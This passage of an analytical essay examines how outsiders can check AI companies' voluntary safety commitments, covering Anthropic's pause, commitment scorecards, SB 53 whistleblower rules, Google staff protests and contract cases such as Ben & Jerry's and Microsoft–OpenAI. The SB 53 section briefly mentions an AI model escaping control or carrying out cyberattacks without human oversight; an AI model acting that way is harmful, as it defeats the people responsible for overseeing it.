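The delay may also have set Anthropic back less than it seems. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Moving 100 specialists is expensive, and many employees would notice if it had not happened, so the staffing change is better evidence of sincerity than the dates. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. ABC News gives no cause, but there was no sign that investors punished the company for slowing down.

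The six-week delay gives both sides of the argument over version 3.0 some support. Karnofsky said that removing the duty to pause would leave Anthropic free to pause when it made sense, and the company then did so. But six weeks is far short of the years he feared, so the delay doesn't test his claim that a long pause would let less careful companies take the lead. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic could accept a delay that long, it could probably also have promised a short pause in advance.

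Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop when a model crossed a threshold and stay stopped until specified protections were in place, whereas in November it chose when to stop and for how long. Amodei's paragraph on the delay describes the new standard only as higher than the one Anthropic had met at the time, so outsiders can't use that description to judge in January whether the company has reached it. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but outsiders can't directly observe what the company believes.

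Amodei now wants legislation that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain thresholds unless safety and security improved to match. This is much the same rule that Anthropic set for itself in 2023, extended to all its competitors. The proposal fits the company's explanation for dropping the promise, and it partly answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic had not pushed hard enough for regulation.

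## How outsiders can tell whether a commitment is kept

In January, outsiders will mostly have to take Anthropic's word that it has met the standard Amodei described, as they do with most voluntary commitments. Disclosure by the company, its staff or an outside reviewer can help, but it strengthens a promise only if someone checks the information and the company has something to lose if the check shows it broke the promise.

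### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check of the eight commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each of the 16 signatories a point for every indicator that its public documents showed it had met. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, though, so it had about five months to act before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of that year.

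The researchers used only what the companies had published, not press reports or leaks. Two of them, working independently from the same documents, scored whether the company had done what it promised in each of the 480 pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team then settled the other 117. The team attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

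The averages differed widely from one commitment to another.

| Commitment | Average score | A detail behind the average |
|---|---|---|
| Helping users recognise AI-generated content | 92% | Companies whose models made no audio or images got the points anyway |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations |
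| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only two companies showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every danger on the White House's list |
| Helping with society's greatest problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
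| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last row uses the figures from the study's summary. In the detailed results, the software company Palantir gets full marks for protecting weights, which would raise the average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero. Protecting weights is the lowest-scoring commitment with either set of figures.

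### One indicator, from promise to score

In the seventh commitment, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams, the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The White House text does not explain what this involves, so a company could claim to have done it by hiring one more person or by letting the team block a product launch.

Wang and colleagues therefore wrote their own test. A company passed if it publicly identified such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources, authority to deal with risks, or both. Only Google and Inflection passed. The researchers credited them with making trust and safety checks part of the pre-launch process and letting their teams use a full range of tools against malicious users. The other 14 companies scored zero, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which had the two highest total scores.

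The point Inflection received shows the weakness of relying on a company's documents as evidence. Most of its staff had moved to Microsoft in March 2024, nine months before the researchers' December cut-off. Inflection may still have had a capable trust and safety team by then, but its documents could have earned it the same point even if nobody had been left to do the work.

A score of zero does not prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything about what they did. A company could have kept most of the others in private and scored zero on them. It might also have had a good reason for not publishing details, since describing how it protects its model weights could help someone steal them. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three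 indicators on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

A company can also score one on a commitment while acting in ways that seem to contradict it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organisations that fight child abuse. Yet the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of that abuse. The researchers knew this but gave Meta the point because they had decided to credit any constructive step. On watermarking, many companies scored well because they had no audio or image models to watermark. Among the eight that had such models, the average score was 84%.

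The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research and standards. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may well do more about safety, but they also include some of the largest technology companies in the world, with plenty of staff to write up what they do. Outsiders can't tell from the scores how much each of these explains the gap, or whether a company acted because of its promise, since it might have tested its models anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies should report, about six months after making a commitment, what they have done to meet it and which of those steps they would not otherwise have taken.

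### What later assessments found

These scores describe companies as they were two years ago. The Future of Life Institute's more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Unlike Wang and colleagues, it used press reports and independent research as well as company documents. It also sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area, then averaged the area grades for each company.

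The table compares the results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), from July of the previous year. An A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | 0.62 | 0.88 | Yes |
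| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | No |

The institute has added indicators and a new reviewer since 2025, so small differences in score mean little. Even so, Anthropic's score stayed almost the same over a year in which the company dropped its promise to pause. The reviewers noticed, and one wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But that promise was only one of many things that went into the grade, so a reader who wants to know whether a company kept a particular promise needs more detail than the overall score gives.

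Mistral and Z.ai both promised in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and the Future of Life Institute found that neither had done so by June 2026, after the Seoul deadline had passed. This finding is stronger than any of the institute's grades because it doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion, and either company could disprove it by pointing to its published framework.

xAI's low score is harder to interpret. It failed to return the survey for the first time since the index began, so part of its fall may reflect silence. But the reviewers also criticised its testing, which included no data on whether its models could automate AI research, and cited reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025), a release about the previous edition, had already attributed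 the gap between the leaders and the rest partly to limited disclosure.

The institute also says that it cannot verify the companies' claims independently and has to assume that their official reports are true. It is not neutral either, because it campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic risks from AI, and several of its reviewers share that concern, as Axios notes in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. One indicator measures whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, though none of these companies had promised to support that call. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights openly, because their customers choose their own safety controls. That objection is fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain the missing framework.

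The index is meant to pressure companies through their reputations, but it is unclear how well this works. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and that more than half now take part, up from almost none at first. That is some evidence that they care, but answering questions takes much less effort than changing a safety policy, and xAI seems to have stopped answering.

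### Which evidence deserves the most weight

The table below ranks five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how directly they show what a company does and how much the company risks by misleading people.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own account | What the company says it does | The company chooses the wording and what to leave out |
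| A change log or marked-up text | Which promise changed, and when | It shows nothing about practice |
| A securities filing | Facts that matter to investors, with legal liability for false statements | It may hardly mention safety promises |
| An outside compliance review | Whether the company took the steps it promised | The company usually hires the reviewer and may control what the public sees |
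| Insiders, especially with documents | What happened, including what managers refused to do | Staff may know only part of the story and risk their careers by telling it |

The best source of evidence depends on the question. If someone only wants to know whether a company has removed a sentence from its policy, they can check a copy with the changes marked and don't need an insider.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub is among the better company accounts. It matches the company's activities to the pledges they are supposed to fulfil, a practice that Wang and colleagues recommended to other developers. But it describes many of Anthropic's methods for assessing risk, including regular evaluations and testing by outside experts, as techniques that the company "may employ", so outsiders could not show that Anthropic had broken its word if it didn't use them. The Hub also describes Anthropic's Risk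 Reports as "subject to review by independent external parties". A reader could take this to mean that outsiders review every report, but the policy automatically requires outside review only for models that cross the threshold for automating AI research. The policy is therefore a safer source than the company's summary of it.

The timing of a disclosure also matters. Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, too late to help anyone decide whether to use it during those weeks.

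Change logs are useful because companies often remove old documents from their websites or place them several pages deep, which made work harder for Wang and colleagues. Outsiders can save a dated copy of any commitment they care about. Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its legally required safety framework must publish its reasons, but the law doesn't require this for a purely voluntary policy.

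Securities filings carry more legal risk than blog posts because investors who buy shares can sue over materially false statements in the filings. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to check each claim and to list everything that could go wrong. Anthropic made such a filing in October 2026, the month before it sold shares to the public. If a company promises a safeguard on its website but warns investors in a filing that it may drop the safeguard at any time, the filing is probably the better guide. But filings exist to inform investors, and a company could break a safety promise without hurting its share price.

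An outside compliance review can go further because the reviewer may see internal records. Anthropic has promised that a third party will review each year whether it followed the procedures in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The reviewer could check whether a Risk Report came out on time and whether at least 200 employees saw the complete version. But a review of procedures would not detect a bad decision by a company that followed all of them. The experts who graded the index gave Anthropic credit for the promise, although one also noted that the company had no independent audit of its safety evaluations. The experts found no audit arrangement in Google DeepMind's framework.

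The Future of Life Institute found similar weaknesses in how companies use outside testers. Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid some of their testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. Only OpenAI said how outside testing fitted in with its internal use of a model. It said the tests had finished only after some period of broad internal use, when any danger to OpenAI itself would already have been present. A review is more useful if the reviewer chooses which records to examine, publishes the findings without the company's approval and reports before the decision is final.

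Insiders have exposed what other sources missed. For example, after resigning from OpenAI, Jan Leike wrote publicly that the Superalignment team had struggled to get computing power. People who knew the team's work then told a reporter how far its allocation had fallen short of the promised share. An anonymous account can be mistaken or unfair, and outsiders usually can't question the source. Several insiders who agree, or one with documents, deserve much more trust.

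### Whom California protects

Staff are more likely to come forward if the law protects them from punishment. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, added such protection for people at AI companies, but its scope is easy to misread because two sets of rules overlap.

California already prohibited companies from punishing employees who report a breach of the law, and SB 53 added new legal duties for AI developers. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee of a large developer is now protected if they tell the authorities that the company is not following its published safety framework or has made a materially false statement about it. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this.

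The second set of rules covers dangers that don't involve breaking a law. It protects only employees who are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. It's unclear who counts as responsible, and a court could include everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team.

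Neither set of rules covers contractors, who often do the testing. Both also require employees to report to a public authority or a suitable person inside the company, so they don't protect someone who takes documents to a journalist. California's law exempts employees' reports from the state's public records rules, according to the California Legislature's summary of the bill. Protected reports may therefore help the attorney general while the public learns nothing from them.

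Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for these reports, send the reporting employee monthly updates and inform the board every quarter. This should make it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint. But the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Employee lawsuits for damages are probably a bigger deterrent, but Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* warns that unclear definitions and remedies will make them slow and expensive.

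Critics object to what legislators cut from California's AI law in the final weeks. Winshell (2025) compared the drafts for the San Francisco Public Press in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Earlier drafts protected contractors, board members and company officers as well as employees. Amendments in early September removed the first three groups and limited the kinds of danger that people could report. The final law also cut the largest fine for a catastrophic incident from $10 million to $1 million, let companies redact trade secrets from their safety reports and dropped a requirement for third-party audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists another late change, under which companies no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use only internally and instead send the state confidential summaries.

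The San Francisco Public Press overstates the limits of SB 53's whistleblower protection when it says that only employees in critical safety roles are covered and that most problems become reportable only after someone has been hurt. It overlooks the general rule for employees who report a breach of the law. Ganz and Koch, who are also critical of the law, write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that it protects all employees in some cases and gives a select group further rights.

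Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that sponsored the bill, defended the narrowing, telling the San Francisco Public Press that protecting too many people could let some of them use the law unfairly and expose trade secrets. This concern may justify limits on what people can disclose publicly, but it is a weaker reason to leave contractors unprotected when they report confidentially to the attorney general.

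Company policies could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic says its employees can anonymously report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, including parts that no law requires it to follow. But by June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI, of the nine companies in the index, had published a whistleblowing policy. The reviewers found that even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report. They also marked Meta down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it, which would discourage others from speaking out regardless of its policy.

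### Staff pressure at Google in 2018 and 2026

Employees can also try to change a decision instead of reporting it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme, and several resigned. Google let the contract end and published its AI Principles, which included the ban on weapons that it removed in 2025.

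Turner, then at DeepMind, tried to get a similar result in 2026, while Google was negotiating its agreement with the Pentagon. Turner doubted that Google would change course even if 100 ordinary engineers resigned, but thought that Pichai would listen to a few people whom the company could hardly replace. The obvious choice was Jeff Dean, a leader of the Gemini project who had signed the 2018 weapons pledge. Turner organised a petition asking Dean to oppose the deal, and by Turner's count about 250 people signed it within a day or two.

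In March, Dean and other AI professionals signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon over the supply chain risk label. Turner, who had recruited Dean and several other signatories, quotes a New York Times report that some Pentagon officials had become reluctant to rely on Google, partly because of the brief and partly because they remembered 2018. Turner takes some credit for this reluctance, which is plausible, but it didn't last, and Google signed the agreement about six weeks later.

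Shortly before that, employees had sent Pichai a letter asking Google to refuse classified AI work. Turner says more than 600 people signed it. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, puts the number at close to 600 when news of the likely deal leaked and, citing an unnamed DeepMind researcher, about 1,000 by early May. Google kept the agreement and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

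Turner resigned over the deal and knew of only one other person who had done so, a director of security for Android. Dean left in August but has not publicly linked the decision to the Pentagon.

Staff had less power in 2026 than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers across the industry, and that companies now hoped AI might replace some engineers. Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. In 2018 staff could see what they were protesting against, but in 2026, according to the unnamed researcher, many had never heard of the agreement because management did not tell them about it.

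The consequences of refusing had also changed, and this may have mattered more. Maven was a single project that Google could give up. If Google had refused in 2026, it could have faced the same treatment as Anthropic, and OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, which set a precedent Google could easily follow. A petition as large as the one in 2018 might have failed for the same reason.

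Publicity had more effect at OpenAI. After OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it, according to Nolan. The decision was easy to attack because OpenAI had just declared support for Anthropic's limits, and unhappy customers could stop paying at once. Google signed later and more quietly, when the terms no longer seemed unusual. Its agreement attracted less attention, although legal experts told Nolan that it looked weaker than OpenAI's.

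Turner had hoped that the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit whose supporters include several famous scientists, would speak out for Anthropic. Its interim director told a conference in Paris in February that members would vote on a public statement. By Turner's account, the association never held the vote or published a statement.

Turner is the only source for much of the inside story, including the size of the first petition, senior managers' assurances that Google would never sign, and several senior colleagues' offers to support Dean if he confronted Pichai. Turner describes a lunch with Dean in March but keeps most of the conversation private. Turner also infers from the agreement's weak terms that Dean never threatened to leave, which could be wrong because Dean may have pushed hard and lost. But Nolan's reporting independently supports the existence of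 the letter, the lack of internal communication and the weakness of the terms.

During this period, Google reportedly withdrew from a military contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review. No public evidence links the withdrawal to the petition or the letter, and by then the AI Principles no longer banned weapons.

Reviewers can judge a drone swarm contest before Google takes part because its military purpose is obvious, but they can't do the same for an agreement that allows any lawful use on classified networks. Turner argues that Google cannot weigh the benefits of a use against its harms if the Pentagon never tells the company about it. Outsiders know even less than Google does, and without the reviewers' reasons for rejecting the drone contest, they can't tell whether Google applied a rule that would also stop the next weapons project or only decided against this contest.

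## What contracts can enforce against a parent company

Google's staff could petition the company over its Pentagon agreement but couldn't sue, because Google had made no contract with them about military use. DeepMind's founders may have had such a contract. Hassabis says the 2014 sale agreement ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology, and a signed sale agreement is normally binding. Nobody is known to have tried to enforce it.

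### The steps of a breach claim

If one of the founders did sue, a court would first ask whether there was a binding agreement. Both sides must have meant to bind themselves, the terms must be definite enough to apply, and each side must usually have given something in return. The sale contract should easily meet these requirements, but the term sheets from Project Mario, the founders' later attempt to spin DeepMind out, probably wouldn't.

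A term sheet occasionally leads to damages. In Delaware, the drug company PharmAthene won about $113 million from its competitor SIGA over a term sheet marked "non binding". SIGA had separately signed a promise to negotiate a licence in good faith along the lines of that term sheet, then demanded far better terms. DeepMind's founders could have brought a similar claim only if Google had signed such a promise, and nobody has reported one.

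Next, the founder would have to show exactly what Google promised. The court would rely on the contract's wording rather than Hassabis's memory of it. Google could argue that the ban covered only its own projects, not those of its cloud customers, or only systems that DeepMind built before the 2023 merger. If the court let the claim proceed past the opening stage, it could order Google to hand over internal documents, which might show how its managers had understood the promise.

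The founder must also sue the right company. A contract binds its signatories and, if its terms provide for it, whoever takes over their obligations. Google signed in January 2014, before Alphabet existed, and a different company in the group may have signed the contracts with military customers. A well-drafted promise would have required Google to make every company in its group comply.

The parties to a contract can sue to enforce it, and sometimes so can an outsider whom they meant to benefit. In England, a 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract allows it, or if the term benefits a person or group that the contract identifies. But the parties can exclude this right, and commercial contracts often do. A founder who had signed personally would be in a much better position to sue than a DeepMind engineer or a civilian in a war zone, who would almost certainly have no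 claim.

Finally, the court would have to choose a remedy. Damages normally compensate a claimant for lost money, but a founder would lose little or no money if Google sold AI to an army. The founder would want an injunction ordering Google to stop, but judges usually grant one only where damages would be inadequate. They are even more reluctant to order specific performance, which makes a party do what it promised, if they would have to supervise the work for years. A court would therefore struggle to make Google run a useful ethics board, though it could fairly easily forbid Google to supply a particular customer.

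### When the parent controls the party that would sue

Founders often sign a sale contract only on behalf of their company, so the buyer makes its promises to a company it will own once the sale closes. If the buyer breaks a promise, the company's directors decide whether to sue, and the buyer can replace them.

The parent can also remove the promise. The parties to a contract can usually change or cancel it by agreement, and the parent can have its subsidiary agree. In a company with several owners, a minority shareholder might be able to sue on the company's behalf, but a wholly owned subsidiary has no minority shareholders. The law generally assumes that a contract between a parent and its solvent, wholly owned subsidiary concerns only those two companies.

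This casts doubt on the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, the contract that reportedly put an ethics board in control of any AGI that DeepMind built. Hodson's source said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, but that would have been true only if someone Google didn't control also had rights under it. If DeepMind and Google were the only parties, Google could have cancelled it at any time since the sale without outsiders knowing.

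The table lists four ways to give someone else such rights.

| Cure | How it helps | How the parent may still get round it |
|---|---|---|
| The sellers keep personal rights | Founders or investors sign in their own names and can sue after the sale | It employs them, pays them for a release or waits for them to lose interest |
| The contract names an outside beneficiary | A charity or university can sue, and the parties need its signature to change the promise | It withholds information, or funds the beneficiary and threatens to stop |
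| An independent board has its own right to sue and its own budget | Directors can hire lawyers without asking the parent | It removes the directors or changes the rules on who may serve |
| Assets or licences revert on breach | The parent loses the technology, and nobody has to prove a financial loss | It has already copied the technology, or it disputes that a breach occurred |

The last cure threatens a parent most and is probably the hardest to draft for AI. The contract needs an outside body to receive the technology, because the parent would still control anything returned to a subsidiary it owns. The technology must also stay separable from the parent's own. Google might have been able to return a single DeepMind model in 2015, but it could hardly return DeepMind's share of Gemini now. English courts also refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects,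 so a clause that took back a multibillion-dollar laboratory over one late report might fail. A clause that ended the parent's licence only for the prohibited use would be easier to defend.

### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 through an American subsidiary, Conopco. The contract was meant to protect Ben & Jerry's social activism permanently, which makes it the closest test outside AI of what DeepMind's founders wanted. The contract is public, and co-founder Ben Cohen attached the July 2000 version to a court statement, Cohen (2022), *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits*.

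The contract set up an 11-member board. Unilever's side chose one member and appointed the chief executive. Seven members were "Class I" directors, who picked their own successors. Conopco had to elect those successors and could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the class requested it in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the brand's integrity. A majority of the board could stop the chief executive from launching a product, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged the action inconsistent with the essentials of the brand.

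This gave the directors much more power than most corporate ethics boards have. But Conopco made the final decision on the annual business plan, chose the chief executive after consulting a committee of directors, and kept responsibility for everything the contract didn't assign to the board. The contract did not expressly give the board a right to sue.

The original Ben & Jerry's merger agreement of April 2000, published as *Exhibit (2)(b)*, lists the third parties who may enforce particular clauses. Two named people, acting together, could enforce the promises on jobs, a living wage, the company's presence in Vermont and a fund for socially minded suppliers, and Conopco had to pay their reasonable legal costs. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, could enforce a one-off donation. Directors could challenge their own removal. Conopco and Ben & Jerry's could not change or waive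 any of these clauses without the written consent of whoever was entitled to enforce it.

That list contains two of the cures in the table, an outside beneficiary and a legal budget. The consent rule also stopped the parent from agreeing with its own subsidiary to drop those promises. Yet nobody on the list could enforce the clauses on the social mission and the brand, so the most unusual promises in the contract had the weakest enforcement. The lawyers may have overlooked this, or Unilever may have refused to go further.

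For two decades this seemed to matter little. According to the plaintiffs in Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2026), the board prevented the closure of a Vermont factory, resisted cheaper ingredients and kept genetically modified ones out of the products. They quote Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, as saying of the arrangement, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The contract may have helped the board even though it was hard to enforce, because Unilever had reason to avoid a public fight with a brand whose customers liked its activism.

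#### The first lawsuit

Relations between the board and Unilever were peaceful until 2021, when the board decided to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements in the occupied West Bank. Unilever then sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent, and the Class I directors sued in July 2022.

They asked for an injunction to stop the sales until the court had decided the case. A federal judge, Andrew Carter, refused that August, even though the April 2000 agreement said that any breach would cause irreparable damage and that the parties could obtain injunctions. According to CBS News' *Judge rejects Ben & Jerry's bid to block ice cream sales*, Carter found the claimed harm "too speculative", partly because the products would carry new Hebrew and Arabic trademarks instead of the English ones. A clause about irreparable harm can help a claimant, but the judge still wants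 evidence of the harm.

The two sides settled in December 2022. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to fund charitable projects, including by giving $2 million a year for at least ten years to a group that supports Palestinian farmers. The Class I directors were parties to this settlement but had not been parties to the merger agreement.

#### The second lawsuit

The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking four statements about Gaza. They later accused it of blocking criticism of President Trump and forcing out a chief executive, Dave Stever, who had cooperated with them. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's, said that Stever had resigned, and argued that the social mission had to be nonpartisan. Ben & Jerry's articles of incorporation, attached to the April 2000 agreement, do describe the mission as "progressive, nonpartisan". The plaintiffs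 replied that the company had criticised governments of both parties for decades. The contract made the board responsible for the mission but didn't specify who would decide what the mission covered.

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within ten days Magnum introduced new rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a code of conduct and a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported in January that six of the eight board members had gone, and that the two who remained had links to Magnum and Unilever. The contract required a written request before Magnum removed a director, and Magnum had not asked for one. Magnum said it hadn't removed the directors, because the new rules had made them ineligible. The defendants call this a lawful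 application of governance rules, according to BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

If courts accept that argument, a parent can get around any ban on removing directors by changing the qualifications for the role. A safer contract would freeze the eligibility rules, or require the independent directors to agree to any new ones.

The Foundation was also under pressure. It had given more than $70 million to social causes since 1985, according to its *BJF Letter Motion Requesting Intervention* (2025). The court let it join the lawsuit in March 2026 (The Spokesman-Review, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*). By July the Foundation said that Magnum had cut its funding and put its operations at risk, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing the money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s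 Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Under the 2000 contract, the annual donations could stop if the Foundation's activities were no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever". An outside beneficiary that depends on the parent company for money on such terms is poorly placed to challenge it.

#### The August 2026 ruling

The directors' main legal argument concerned who can enforce a contract between a subsidiary and the parent that controls it. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the merger agreement but its board was not, so the directors tried to sue in the company's name. Unilever said that only the parent or the chief executive it appoints could do that. The plaintiffs replied that Unilever was asking the court to believe it would sue itself, and that a promise enforceable only in that way was worthless.

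On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel ruled against them on this point. He accepted that the clauses giving the board authority were "in tension" with those limiting the directors' power to sue. But he found that the contract outlined the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include suing on the company's behalf (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, according to *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (Claims Journal, 2026).

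The ruling is hard on the directors but a reasonable reading of the contract. Experienced lawyers had listed who could enforce which clause, and a judge who added anyone else would have been rewriting the deal. But the plaintiffs are right that, although the board still has primary responsibility for the mission on paper, no independent person can sue in the company's name when the parent ignores it.

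In the two claims that survived in full, the plaintiffs say that Unilever failed to make payments due under the 2022 settlement, $2.5 million to Ben & Jerry's and $2 million for the farmers. Castel let the directors sue over this money on their own behalf, probably because they had signed the settlement themselves. The payments are definite sums, so a court can tell whether Unilever made them. The directors can also challenge the new eligibility rules. This fits the April 2000 list, which let directors contest their own removal.

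Magnum has replaced Unilever as the main defendant. The plaintiffs opposed this because they wanted a jury to see Unilever answer for its own conduct. Still, the April 2000 agreement binds the parties' successors, so the spin-off didn't free the business from the contract. Voluntary promises are less likely than contracts to survive a change of ownership, as xAI's purchase by SpaceX showed.

The case continues, but the independent directors have already lost their seats. For Cohen, the case is about the "heart and soul" of the company and whether it will keep taking unpopular positions (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Even if the directors win every remaining claim, they may get money and perhaps their seats back, but not a court's protection for what the company says in public.

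DeepMind's founders would have needed the terms in Ben & Jerry's contract plus a clause letting each independent director enforce every governance term in their own name and at the parent's expense. They would also have needed someone outside Google willing to use that right. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and later joined Microsoft, so he no longer depends on Google. If he signed the 2014 agreement personally and kept his rights under it, he may be better placed than Hassabis to enforce it.

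### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

A promise can also disappear when both parties are independent and well advised. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, its licence covered only technology OpenAI developed before AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI presented the limit as a way to keep its most powerful technology under the control of a body with a duty to humanity.

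According to press reports, the parties later made the limit more commercial in a 2023 agreement that tied AGI to a system's ability to earn about $100 billion in profits for investors. Profit is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it has little to do with whether a system is dangerous. A model could become capable of taking over most research laboratories' work long before it earned that much.

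Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their arrangement in October 2025 as part of OpenAI's conversion into its present structure. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI. Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models that come after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. The companies amended the arrangement again in April 2026 so that OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress.

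The clause that would once have denied Microsoft access to AGI now does very little. The companies renegotiated it without breaching their contract. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and in return Microsoft wanted to be sure that OpenAI's board could not suddenly end its licence by declaring that AGI had been reached. Having an independent panel judge such a declaration is even an improvement on leaving the decision to an interested party.

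The clause had supposedly protected the public, but no member of the public had to agree to the change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could set conditions for the restructuring because a charity was involved, but they weren't parties to the licence. If OpenAI had wanted the limit to hold even when the company needed money, it could have required an outside charity to sign any amendment. Microsoft might then have refused to invest, or paid less.

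### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce promises that OpenAI had made before any of these contracts. He helped found OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He argued that Altman and Brockman had promised to run it as a charity for the benefit of humanity, but broke that promise by building a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars with Microsoft's help.

Musk's first lawsuit, filed in a California state court in February 2024, relied on a "Founding Agreement" that he had pieced together from emails and OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. No single signed document had that name, so it was hard to show that the founders had settled on definite terms. He dropped the case that June and sued again in federal court in August.

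The federal case relied more on the law of charities. Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which required OpenAI to use them for the purpose he had intended, and that the defendants had unjustly enriched themselves. This avoided some of the difficulty of proving a contract, but he still had to prove what that purpose was and that OpenAI had departed from it. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers decided there was enough evidence for a trial, which opened in Oakland in late April.

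In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted that finding. OpenAI therefore won without a decision on whether it had broken its founding promises. Musk said he would appeal.

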